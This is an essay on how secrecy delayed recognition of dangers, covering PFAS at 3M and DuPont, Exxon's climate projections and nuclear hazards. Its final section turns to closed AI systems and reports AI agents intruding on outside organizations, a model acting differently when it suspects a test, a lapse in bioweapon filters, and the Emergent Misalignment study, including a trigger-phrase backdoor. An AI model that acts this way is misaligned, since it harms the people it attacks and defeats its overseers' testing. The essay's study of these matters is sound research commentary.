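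On August 14 Guy asked 3M where the substance might be coming from, and mentioned Teflon pans and Scotchgard. Crawford recorded the company's answer in a confidential 3M memo, *Fluorocarbons in Human Blood Plasma* (1975): "We plead ignorance". The 3M employees told Guy that Scotchgard was a polymer, not the kind of acid he had found. Crawford thought the least unlikely source was a residue of the chemical that 3M sold to DuPont for making Teflon, though he considered this far-fetched. He assured his colleagues that he had not suggested it to Guy.

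Crawford wanted 3M's specialists to talk to the professors' chemist, and he wondered whether fluorochemicals in the blood might have medical uses, so the memo does not read like the start of a cover-up. He proposed animal experiments partly because of those possible uses and partly "from a defensive point of view". According to 3M's *Telephone Call from Dr. Warren S. Guy* (1975), Guy called again on August 22, hoping to trace the source before he and Taves presented their findings in Chicago a few days later.

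3M's *Organic Fluorine Compounds in Blood Chronology*, an internal list of events, shows that on November 6 the company's central laboratory matched PFOS to the data Guy and Taves had presented. On December 16, three 3M employees visited the professors and offered to try to identify the compound. The chronology does not record anyone telling them about the match, and when Guy and Taves published their work, they still proposed that the compound was PFOA.

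In February 1976 the laboratory developed an accurate test for these compounds at parts per billion, and over the following months 3M used it on its own staff:

| Date in 1976 | Blood tested | Organic fluorine compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| April 14 | Four laboratory staff | 100 times in some |
| June 29 | Workers at the Chemolite plant, Minnesota | 1,000 times in some |
| August 23 | Exposed workers at Cordova, Illinois | Up to 50 times |
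| September 9 | Mice fed Scotchban, a paper treatment | 4,000 times |
| October 8 | Workers at Decatur, Alabama | Up to 300 times |

In one mildly reassuring result, the blood levels of people who had worked with fluorochemicals more than 20 years earlier had returned to normal. "Normal" meant the level in people with no special exposure, whose blood already contained the chemicals.

The animal studies were less reassuring. According to EWG's *For decades, polluters knew PFAS chemicals were dangerous but hid risks*, a campaign group's timeline with links to company documents, 3M found PFOS "more toxic than anticipated" in 1977. A year later the company found damage to the spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow of test animals, and concluded that both PFOS and PFOA "should be regarded as toxic". 3M did publish some of what it knew. In 1980 its medical director reported in a journal the high levels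 in workers' blood, but said the exposure had caused no ill health.

### Kris Hansen finds it again

In 1997 a 3M manager asked Kris Hansen, a chemist who had worked there for about a year, to test human blood for the company's fluorochemicals. ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) tells her story, and the blog Isegoria quotes some of the main passages. Hansen found one of the chemicals, PFOS, practically everywhere, and her equipment was not faulty. Her team also found it in Swedish blood from 1957 and 1971, but not in blood collected before 3M created it.

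A colleague, Richard Newmark, then told Hansen that two academics had found a fluorochemical in human blood more than 20 years earlier and had asked 3M about it. Newmark was one of the analysts Crawford had telephoned in 1975. Hansen had been rediscovering what 3M's central laboratory already knew, much as the Oak Ridge chemists had lacked facts well known at Los Alamos. According to ProPublica, her bosses later halted her work.

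In 1998, 3M told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that PFOS was in the general population's blood. In May 2000 it announced that it would phase out the original Scotchgard and most other products made with PFOS and PFOA. San Diego Earth Times' *The Scotchgard Papers* attributes the decision to the threat of EPA action. It also quotes 3M executive Charles Reich, who told the *Washington Post* that finding PFOS in blood banks was "a complete surprise". Reich himself may have been surprised, but 3M had tested Red Cross blood in early 1976. On a later web page, 3M credits research it conducted or sponsored with discovering the chemicals around the world, describes the levels as typically low, and compares them to traces of hundreds of other substances in the body.

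Rich Purdy left 3M in February 2000, after 19 years. He told Minnesota Public Radio (2005) that he had no carpets in his house because of what he had learned at 3M.

### What the DuPont documents contained

Outsiders know much of this history because the Tennants, a West Virginia farming family, sued DuPont in 1998. DuPont had dumped more than 7,100 tons of sludge containing PFOA, which seeped into the ground and local water. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The Tennants' lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained company papers this way and later gave a collection of them to the University of California, San Francisco.

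In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) examined all 39 documents in the collection, which date from 1961 to 2006. To compare these with the public record, they searched a medical database for studies of PFAS toxicity published up to 2002 and found 595 papers, only 66 of them from before 1980.

The earliest document is a 1961 report by Dorothy Hood, DuPont's chief of toxicology. She found that the materials enlarged rats' livers even at low doses and advised staff to handle them "with extreme care". A 1970 memo described C8 as "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 DuPont's laboratory gave two dogs a single dose each of a PFOA salt, and both died within two days.

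DuPont's physician also found unusually many abnormal liver tests among employees near the Teflon process. The company had the samples reexamined, chose the laboratory with the wider range of "normal", and decided there was no conclusive evidence of a problem. A survey of eight workers' pregnancies found that two babies had been born with eye or face defects. DuPont moved women away from C8 in 1981 but told employees it knew of no evidence that C8 had caused birth defects at the company. The year before, it had prepared a memo with 3M that compared C8's toxicity to that of table salt.

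Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies relied more on "the production of silence" than on spreading doubt. They found no sign in the 39 documents they studied that the companies paid for favorable research, but *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* (2019) cites other industry documents that describe a strategy to "command the science". The 39 documents are a small collection that a plaintiffs' lawyer obtained for his cases, so they are good evidence of what DuPont knew but not of everything it did in response.

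How far public knowledge lagged behind what the companies knew depends on what counts as knowledge. Gaber and colleagues give a lag of forty years from 1970 in their paper's abstract, but at least 21 years in their results. They also date public knowledge of PFAS toxicity to the late 1990s, less than thirty years after the memo. The first firm evidence of disease in people came roughly forty years after the memo, which contained no such evidence. A 1988 DuPont report described C8's "moderate acute oral toxicity", but acute toxicity is the effect of a single dose and reveals little about the effects of drinking traces of C8 for twenty years.

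The open literature was thin, but animal studies published in the 1980s showed liver damage and tumors, and by the end of the decade some researchers warned that PFOA might be a severe health risk. Researchers had trouble tracking PFOA through the body because, until at least 1990, nobody sold it with the radioactive label that such studies use.

### The C8 Science Panel

The best evidence of how PFOA affects people came from another lawsuit. Jack Leach and other residents near DuPont's plant sued over PFOA in their drinking water. In the settlement, DuPont agreed to pay for a study by three epidemiologists acceptable to both sides, known as the C8 Science Panel. About 69,000 people gave blood and medical histories in 2005 and 2006. The panel estimated their past exposure from where they had lived and how much PFOA the plant had released, then checked whether disease was more common among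 the more exposed.

The panel had to decide whether each disease had a "probable link" to PFOA, meaning that a connection was more likely than not. Before anyone knew what the panel would find, DuPont had agreed not to dispute, in the residents' individual claims, that PFOA could cause any disease that met this standard. The residents had agreed to give up claims over any disease that did not.

In 2011 and 2012 the panel found probable links to kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link to many other conditions, including diabetes, stroke and birth defects. The two babies in DuPont's survey were therefore weaker evidence than they look in hindsight, though the company still owed its workers the facts. DuPont and its spun-off chemicals business, Chemours, later paid $670.7 million to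 settle more than 3,500 claims.

In August 1975, 3M received the first evidence that the general population was contaminated, and by early 1976 it had the correct explanation. Public recognition came in 2000, and secrecy accounts for nearly all of that delay. It is harder to judge how much secrecy delayed recognition of the harm to health. The first evidence of harm dates from 1961, and the correct explanation, at least for PFOA, from 2011 and 2012. No secret study had already answered the panel's question. But if university scientists had seen the workers' blood tests and the animal results in the late 1970s, they would have had good reason to start such a study then.

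### Penalties and the rules in 2026

Since the 1970s, the Toxic Substances Control Act has required American companies to tell the EPA promptly about evidence of a substantial risk from their chemicals. In 2004, the EPA accused DuPont of failing to do so. DuPont settled without admitting liability, paying a $10.25 million penalty and about $6.2 million for environmental projects. The penalty was the largest the agency had obtained under an environmental law, but the whole settlement was less than 2 percent of a year's revenue from PFOA. In 2006, 3M paid about $1.5 million for late reports, many of them on PFAS, that it had identified by auditing its own files.

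DuPont long maintained that its chemicals were harmless at the levels people encountered. In 1991 it claimed in a draft press release that C8, also called PFOA, had no known ill effects in humans at the concentrations detected in groundwater. In 2006 one of its vice presidents urged the EPA to announce that Teflon products were safe and that PFOA had no known effects on human health. Finished Teflon contains little PFOA, so the claim about Teflon products was easier to defend than the claim about the chemical. The current DuPont company, formed in 2019, says it never made PFOA or PFOS.

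In April 2024, the United States set its first national limits on PFAS in drinking water, allowing 4 parts per trillion each of PFOA and PFOS and limiting four other PFAS. In May 2026, the EPA proposed moving water suppliers' deadline for meeting the PFOA and PFOS limits from 2029 to 2031 and dropping the limits on the other four, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. Utilities and industry are challenging the 2024 rule in a federal appeals court, which heard arguments in September. Neither proposal was final as of November 21, Jones (2026) reported in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*.

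The European Union may go much further. CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, a law firm's summary, describes a proposal to restrict about 14,000 PFAS together, with exemptions for some uses. This would stop companies from replacing a restricted compound with a closely related, untested one. A committee of the EU's chemicals agency backed the restriction on November 19, and legislation is due in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). Euronews' *EU has failed to curb harmful 'forever chemicals', auditors warn* (2026) reports criticism of the EU's record so far. Générations Futures' *les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants* (2026) reports that the EU has just added a group of long-chain PFAS acids to its list of persistent pollutants.

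### Exxon's climate projections

The oil company Exxon also had research that contradicted its public statements, but scientists elsewhere were publishing the same conclusions. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 published papers by the company's scientists. They found 16 temperature projections, dated 1977 to 2003. Depending on the measure, 63 to 83 percent of these were consistent with later warming. The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, while academic and government models of the period gave 0.19°C.

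Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one no better than assuming that the temperature would not change scores zero. The projections in Exxon's documents averaged 67 percent and the independent ones 69 percent.

Some of Exxon's work was secret. A 1982 briefing containing one of the projections was marked as proprietary and for authorized company use only. But a climate scientist who read Exxon's files in 1985 would have learned very little about the climate. Exxon's scientists usually built their models with academics, and five of the twelve documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers. The projection with the highest score, 99 percent, was published in 1985.

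A senator or a shareholder would have learned more from Exxon's forecasts. In 1988 an internal memo advised the company to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions, and his successor called climate models "not competent" in 2013. People arguing over climate policy could have answered both men with their own company's forecasts. Secrecy therefore distorted the public argument more than it delayed the discovery. ExxonMobil says that those who accuse it of having known are wrong in their conclusions. Two of the three authors, Supran and Oreskes, have advised on lawsuits against the company, though anyone can check their comparison against the temperature record.

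Outsiders had no equivalent research on PFAS. The producers knew which compounds to look for and which products contained them, and they employed the most heavily exposed workers.

### How company secrets work in practice

3M kept its findings private without depending on official markings. When Minnesota Public Radio asked about a short-lived practice of stamping documents, 3M's Larry Zobel recalled a stamp reading "attorney-client privilege", a claim that can keep papers out of a lawsuit. He said it had little effect and that "we always knew everything would be transparent".

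Companies can also choose who learns a secret. 3M and DuPont exchanged toxicology results for years but told people living near the plants nothing, much as the AEC had privately warned Kodak about fallout. In 2000, the water utility in Lubeck, West Virginia, told its customers that their water contained PFAS. The only reassurance it could offer was DuPont's statement that DuPont's own exposure guidelines protected human health.

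Guy and Taves were free to publish, and courts can force a company to hand over its files, whereas the government can usually keep classified papers out of a private lawsuit by citing national security. But this legal process starts only after someone has been harmed, suspects the cause and finds a lawyer, and a settlement can end it early. A judge may also order the parties to keep the documents confidential. Crawford's memo carries a notice that 3M produced it under such an order, in a Minnesota case filed almost thirty years after Guy's call. Gaber and colleagues want future settlements to require companies to make their documents public. In an interview with St. Martin (2023), one of the researchers called for laws requiring companies to disclose what they know about their products, which would not depend on anyone suing.

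## How much of each delay was due to secrecy

Secrecy can explain most of one delay and almost none of another. 3M and DuPont kept quiet about PFAS even though the information wasn't classified. Scientists overlooked nuclear winter for years when hardly anyone was hiding it. The table compares the cases. It lists strontium and iodine separately, and does the same for the discovery that PFAS were in everyone's blood and the discovery that one of them, PFOA, is linked to disease.

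| Danger | First evidence | Correct explanation | Public recognition | Who did not know | Who made the discovery | Strongest explanation other than secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge | 1944 | Soon afterwards | 1944 for managers and engineers | Chemists, engineers and workers | Segrè and theorists from Los Alamos | The Army's mistaken estimate |
| Bravo's fallout | March 1, 1954 | About a week later | February 1955 | Islanders, fishermen, civil defense planners | Task force analysts; scientists in Japan and Britain | Poor reasoning from an earlier test |
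| Strontium-90 in food | 1949 | 1953 to 1957 | 1955 to 1957 | The public, for a few years | AEC scientists | Very few measurements |
| Iodine-131 in milk | 1953 | 1962 to 1963 | 1963; county estimates in 1997 | Parents and dairy farmers | Hanford biologists, Van Middlesworth, Knapp | No systematic testing of milk |
| High-altitude EMP | April 1958 | 1963 | 1964 in print, 1981 in the news | Physicists without clearances, utilities | Longmire | Failed instruments and a halt in testing |
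| Nuclear winter | Mid-1960s | 1982 to 1983 (size still disputed) | 1982 to 1983 | Almost everyone, insiders included | Atmospheric and planetary scientists | Professional habit and missing science |
| RBMK shutdown rods | Late 1983 | Mechanism in 1984, size after the 1986 accident | 1987 | Operators, foreign experts | Soviet engineers; later, Western analysts | Belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur |
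| PFAS in the public's blood | August 1975 | Early 1976 | 2000 | Customers, neighbors, regulators | Guy and Taves, then 3M's laboratory | Little follow-up of Guy and Taves's published work |
| Disease linked to PFOA | 1961 | 2011 to 2012 | 2011 to 2012 | Workers, neighbors, university scientists | C8 Science Panel | No large study of exposed people |

The delay between the correct explanation and public recognition is the easiest to attribute to secrecy, because records show who already understood the danger. The AEC understood Bravo's fallout for eleven months before it published the distances, and 3M knew for about 24 years that its chemicals were in the public's blood. But secrecy is not always the cause of this delay. Engineers at power companies could have read about EMP from 1964, but few did.

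Until someone finds the correct explanation, insiders are puzzled too, so estimating the delay due to secrecy means guessing whether outsiders would have found it sooner. The effect of secrecy is fairly clear at Oak Ridge, because a single talk ended the ignorance. With EMP and iodine, several years passed largely because people lacked good measurements, and nobody can say how much a wider readership would have shortened the delay.

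On this evidence, secrecy caused most of the delay at Oak Ridge, after Bravo and for PFAS in blood. It caused a smaller, uncertain share of the delay for EMP, iodine, the RBMK rods and the diseases linked to PFOA, and very little for strontium and nuclear winter.

### Five ways secrecy did harm

Errors last longer when few people can check them. Bethe's low estimate of EMP survived a measurement that contradicted it. By contrast, rival groups with their own satellites corrected Bell's published overestimate of the Starfish radiation belt. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) found a similar contrast in the Second World War. British and German scientists both made mistakes in measuring graphite and wrongly concluded that it would not work in a reactor. The Americans told the British about their mistake, but the Germans never found out about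 theirs. Published errors can also last for years, however, as Kompaneets's mistaken theory of EMP did.

Secrecy can also keep out specialists from other fields, and Oak Ridge is the best example. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, warned that access rules stricter than an ordinary clearance could leave a project with too few competent people. It examined one such project closely and concluded that the extra restrictions should never have applied. The evidence from the other cases is weaker because nobody can test whether a geologist would have foreseen Bravo's fallout or an astronomer would have explained the Yucca signal. Outside specialists did discover nuclear winter without secret data.

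The evidence is strongest that secrecy kept warnings from the people exposed. Rongelap's islanders, Chernobyl's operators and the people near DuPont's plant all lacked facts that others had. The AEC could warn people when it chose to, as it did when it gave Kodak advance notice of fallout. It is less certain how much good the warnings would have done, since Val Peterson kept promoting evacuation even after he had the fallout figures.

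In other cases, outsiders knew about a danger but had to argue about it without the data. Civil defense planners were in this position after Bravo, as was Rabinowitz over EMP. Open data do not settle every dispute, though. Researchers at Los Alamos and the universities still disagree about nuclear winter, even though they have published their calculations.

Finally, the organization running a program often judged its hazards too. The AEC did this for nuclear tests, the Soviet ministry responsible for the RBMK controlled the safety regulator until 1984, and 3M and DuPont tested their own chemicals. An organization can also misjudge its own work in public, but secrecy makes the mistake harder to challenge. Secrecy can also be used to protect the organization. According to Physics World's review of *Restricted Data* (2021), Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, the AEC quietly stretched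 the Restricted Data label to cover information that might hurt its own position, including experiments in which scientists injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without telling them. Some insiders resisted pressure to use secrecy this way, as Gofman did over Knapp's work on iodine. In 1972 President Nixon signed an order forbidding officials to use secrecy to hide errors or avoid embarrassment.

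### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

A small group in the Manhattan Project raised the possibility of a side effect that would have been the worst of all, though it turned out not to be real. In the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos existed, about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how a hydrogen bomb might work. Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighboring air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread around the world.

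In a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer became alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether the reaction was possible and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he returned. Later, at Los Alamos, Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski study the question more thoroughly.

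Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946. A nuclear fire in the air could spread only if the burning region gained energy faster than it lost it, and very hot air loses energy by radiation. Where the three men were unsure of a number, they chose a value that made the danger look greater, and they assumed that nitrogen was much more reactive than they had reason to believe. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin became narrow only at temperatures that would have required bombs far larger than any under consideration, and even there another effect would have removed more energy. They nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

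The report stayed secret until 1973, but Bethe (1946) had already explained the reasoning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March, five months before the report. He estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees. The centers of ordinary stars are about twenty times hotter, and even there the most likely reactions take millions of years. He concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins", but wrote that anyone planning to test an improved design should repeat the calculation.

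Several circumstances made this danger easier to catch than the others. Teller's question concerned the same physics that the group had met to discuss, and Bethe was an authority on fusion, whereas the chemists at Oak Ridge had no such expert in the building. The physicists could also get a reliable answer on paper by assuming the worst about whatever they did not know, while Longmire needed recordings from a test. Finally, ignition would have killed them along with everyone else, which gave them a stronger reason to look hard than people had with fallout on a distant atoll.

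The war also helped, because most of the best scientists were doing secret work full time, as the Defense Science Board's task force, whose nine members included Teller, pointed out. A secret project could bring together people with varied training. The task force thought this would be exceedingly difficult by 1970, when many able scientists had little to do with military research. One success in 1942 is therefore a poor guide to what a smaller or less talented group would catch.

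Even this group did not inform everyone who mattered. According to Bethe, Compton never saw the calculations and went on worrying. Compton discussed the episode with the writer Pearl Buck in 1959, and she reported that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the figure as three in a million. Bethe later said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance at all. Bethe had once been more guarded, when Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

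The story resurfaced in 1975, when H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist in Chicago, used Buck's account to warn of an "ultimate catastrophe" and asked for new computer calculations. Within weeks, Livermore sent the government a rebuttal, *LLL Comments on "The Ultimate Catastrophe"* (Batzel, 1975). In 1979 two Livermore scientists published a more general analysis in a physics journal and found that no explosion could set off a spreading nuclear reaction in the Earth's present air or oceans. Dudley was wrong about the physics, but his challenge seems to have led to a better public answer.

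### Should so few people have decided?

The physicists were right, but Ord questions whether they had done enough to be sure. Nobody outside the project reviewed the calculation, and the scientists wanted the bomb to work, which could have biased them. He also doubts that one country, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for humanity that the checking was thorough enough. He suggests the project could have appointed one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to study the problem independently.

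Ord points to Bravo as evidence that such experts can be badly wrong. Its designers knew more about fusion than the 1942 group and had spent longer on their calculation, yet the bomb was more than twice as powerful as they expected. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, an online essay, defends the wartime physicists on the grounds that some of the best minds of their generation did the calculations and reviewed them together, which was the responsible thing to do.

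The comparison with Bravo is weaker than Ord suggests. An error of that size might have eliminated the narrowest safety margin in the 1946 report, but only at temperatures no planned bomb could reach. At the temperatures a bomb would really produce in air, Bethe's estimate left room for an error of many powers of ten. It was more worrying that the physicists might have overlooked some other way for the reaction to spread, which Konopinski and his co-authors admitted they could not completely rule out. People who have worked through an argument together may well miss the same thing, so a separate team would have been worth having. It could have worked under the same secrecy with little extra effort.

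A second team would not have answered Ord's objection about who had the right to decide. The government could hardly have consulted the public without revealing the bomb. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, raised a similar concern in 1946 about the first planned underwater test. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but thought the case for taking even a tiny risk of such a disaster looked very weak to an outsider. He also feared people would turn against science if they later learned the scientists had relied on flimsy evidence.

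Secrecy also kept the American calculations from Germany, whose bomb could have caused ignition just as easily as an American one, if ignition had been possible. A second American team could not have solved this problem. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given him no final answer on whether a chain reaction could be kept under control.

### Two official studies of classification

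The Defense Science Board's task force thought the government could usefully cut the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent. It doubted that important secrets would last more than about a year, and suspected that classification sometimes hid information from America's friends better than from its enemies. It warned that classifying technical work could "easily do far more harm than good by stifling critical discussion and review". As evidence, it noted that the American lead in computers and microwave electronics grew after the government released wartime research in 1946. Some members favored complete openness, but the group agreed that this was impractical.

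The task force still wanted to keep serious weaknesses in military systems secret, especially before they were fixed, but said that secrecy must not stop people from recognizing a weakness or lead them to leave it in place. Fourteen years later, the RBMK's designers kept a weakness in the shutdown rods secret and left it in place.

A commission set up by Congress and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reached similar conclusions in 1997. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. About three million people in government and industry could classify information, and officials had made an estimated 3.6 million new classification decisions in 1995. When deciding whether to classify something, they considered only the damage disclosure might do to national security. The commission proposed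 a law that would also make them weigh the public benefit of disclosure. Under such a law, someone would have had to consider Peterson's evacuation plans before withholding the map of Bravo's fallout.

Congress did not enact most of the commission's proposals. A brief period of openness at the Energy Department in the 1990s also had little lasting effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which cites Wellerstein's book. Officials could not take back what they had released, but later energy secretaries mostly returned to secrecy.

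Both official studies support the view that unnecessary secrecy obstructs criticism. Neither tried to count the hazards that secrecy had hidden, and the task force relied mainly on its members' experience. Wellerstein is wary of general verdicts, concluding in a passage quoted in *Reviews of Restricted Data* that "there has never been a simple, singular thing called nuclear secrecy". That fits these cases, in which a security rule, a fear of bad publicity and a company's silence had similar effects.

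### Missing cases

A list of dangers discovered late cannot show how often secrecy delays a discovery. That would require comparing how many dangers secret and open programs each caught and missed. Nearly all of the cases in the table come from secret programs that recognized a danger late. But secret programs sometimes address a possible danger in time, as they did with atmospheric ignition and with the evacuation of Ujelang before the Mike test. Mike attracts much less attention than Bravo because it hurt no islanders.

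People also ignore dangers that are public knowledge. Doctors warned openly in the 1920s about adding lead to gasoline, but American drivers burned leaded fuel for decades afterwards. In *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan describes a Princeton researcher's survey of 1,000 Cubans in the spring of 1960, which found that they overwhelmingly supported Fidel Castro. The results were public, and American agencies received them. A year later the United States backed the Bay of Pigs invasion, which depended on a popular revolt that never came. Moynihan suspected that officials would have paid more attention if the survey had been classified, because in a culture of secrecy "that which is not secret is easily disregarded or ...".

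Similarly, Ord notes that American physicists published the discovery of neptunium, an important step toward plutonium, in a prominent journal in 1940. Soviet scientists apparently did not notice the article until their spies drew attention to plutonium three years later. If scientists racing to build a bomb could miss it, the right people could also miss a published warning.

Comparisons within a single case are more reliable because they do not depend on which cases are on the list. For example, makers of photographic film got fallout forecasts that dairy farmers did not, and the Oak Ridge engineers worked on the plant both before and after they learned the physics. Such comparisons are good evidence that information helped when it reached people who could use it, but there are too few to estimate how often it would help.

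Some of the dates may also change as the government releases more records. In March 1947, two years before the AEC began Project Gabriel, the Los Alamos physicist Reines estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the world's air with radioactivity. The document has declassification review markings from 2024. Other early warnings may still be secret.

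## What outsiders can see of closed AI systems, and which failures came to light late

Much as 3M and DuPont did, AI companies publish what they choose, and outsiders can rarely look at the rest. They have been more forthcoming than the chemical makers in one respect, since OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their own failures in 2026. But their strongest models often work for months where only employees can see them, and governments run some models on classified networks. When AI agents intruded on outside organizations in 2026, most of the victims whose reactions are known noticed nothing until the developer told them.

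### Models that stay inside the company

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, gave an early warning about closed systems in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. Stix and colleagues predicted that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first and would never release some of them. They gave largely commercial reasons. Researchers are the scarcest workers at an AI company, so a model that can do part of their job may be worth more inside the company than as a product. Keeping it internal also gives rivals less to copy. Stix and colleagues had little evidence of how companies ran such models and could not tell how thoroughly staff tested them.

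Company documents have since confirmed the main prediction. In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic wrote that its staff were heavily using Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to write code and generate data. Only certain customers had access to it. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

People learn a lot about a released model by using it, and their complaints often lead the company to fix problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals, and that most legal duties to disclose begin only when a company releases a model.

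Companies also now reveal less about the models they do release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual scorecard, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of the drop came from adding new questions and scoring some companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time, but the researchers still concluded that earlier progress had reversed. Most companies publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities, but they say little about their methods and seldom involve outsiders, so readers can't repeat the tests.

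### Classified networks

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, and said agencies were already using them in classified settings. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network. In these settings, government secrecy is added to the company's own. An engineer who knows the model well may lack the clearance or the official need to know how the agency uses it. The officer who sees it fail may not know enough about the model to tell a harmless slip from a serious fault. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police could tell the public what an AI model had done to them, but a user on a classified network generally could not.

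In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) considered the use of its models inside the company and inside a major government. It argued that its models as of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Readers outside government cannot check that argument against what the models do on classified networks.

### Four levels of access

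How much a researcher can find out depends on what the developer lets them touch. There are roughly four levels:

| Access | What the researcher can do | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers | Bad answers or actions that someone thinks to test for and that happen often enough to see |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy of the model on new examples, without seeing inside it | Unexpected changes after further training, and abilities the model normally refuses to use |
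| Activations and weights | Measure and alter the model's internal calculations | The causes of a failure, and information that affects the model's answers without appearing in them |
| Training records | Read the data, logs and transcripts from training and testing | When a failure began, how often it happened and what set it off |

Anyone can query a released model, but the product differs from the bare model that the company's staff work with. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack computer systems during the same kind of test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT. The lower rate is good for customers, but an outside tester who has only ChatGPT might need a hundred times as many attempts to see the behavior that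 employees see.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set by training, and its activations are the intermediate results it computes from a particular prompt. Anyone can examine both in an open-weight model, which its developer has published for download, but companies seldom let outsiders examine those of their best closed models. A tester who sees only a model's answers cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it is being tested, while one who can also examine the activations has a chance of finding out. This problem arose when Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it released in October 2025. According to the official test report, part of which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic put the model in extreme situations, such as an opportunity to frame someone for a financial crime, and the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic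 suspected that the model was also aware of this when it said nothing, so the company distrusted the results and did not publish them in full.

Some failures lie outside the model, and only company records can reveal them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access in that time and produced about 133 million exchanges. Researchers who tested the public version of Claude could not have discovered the gap, because it affected only those platforms. The contractors could have, but most had no reason to ask the kind of question the filters block.

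A researcher with one kind of access may lack simpler kinds. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in read more than a thousand transcripts but could not prompt the main model involved.

### Emergent misalignment, 2025

Outsiders made a surprising discovery about AI models using only fine-tuning. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which described an experiment on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which retrains a copy of a model on examples a customer sends and lets the customer use that copy. They supplied 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant provided code with security flaws without mentioning them. None of the examples concerned ethics or politics.

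The researchers then asked the retrained model ordinary questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave malicious or disturbing answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did this. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, which is a better guide to how common the effect was. They called the effect *emergent misalignment* because training on one narrow bad habit had made the model's behavior broadly worse.

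The researchers also trained copies of the model on slightly different examples to find the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, and training on the same flawed code had almost no effect when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough, and the harm seemed to depend on the assistant deceiving the user. Another copy learned to write flawed code only when a request contained a particular phrase. It then gave disturbing answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have judged the model normal.

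OpenAI owned the model and could see far more fine-tuning than Betley's group could, yet Betley's group published first. This is some evidence that closed companies miss things, though employees may have seen the effect earlier without disclosing it. Public access to fine-tuning did not lead to a quick discovery either. OpenAI had let customers fine-tune GPT-4o since August 2024 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo since August 2023. Betley's group found a weaker form of the effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a curious customer could have found it a year and a half sooner. But customers have little reason to ask a coding assistant for its views on humanity, because they usually fine-tune a model to do a job and then check whether it does that job.

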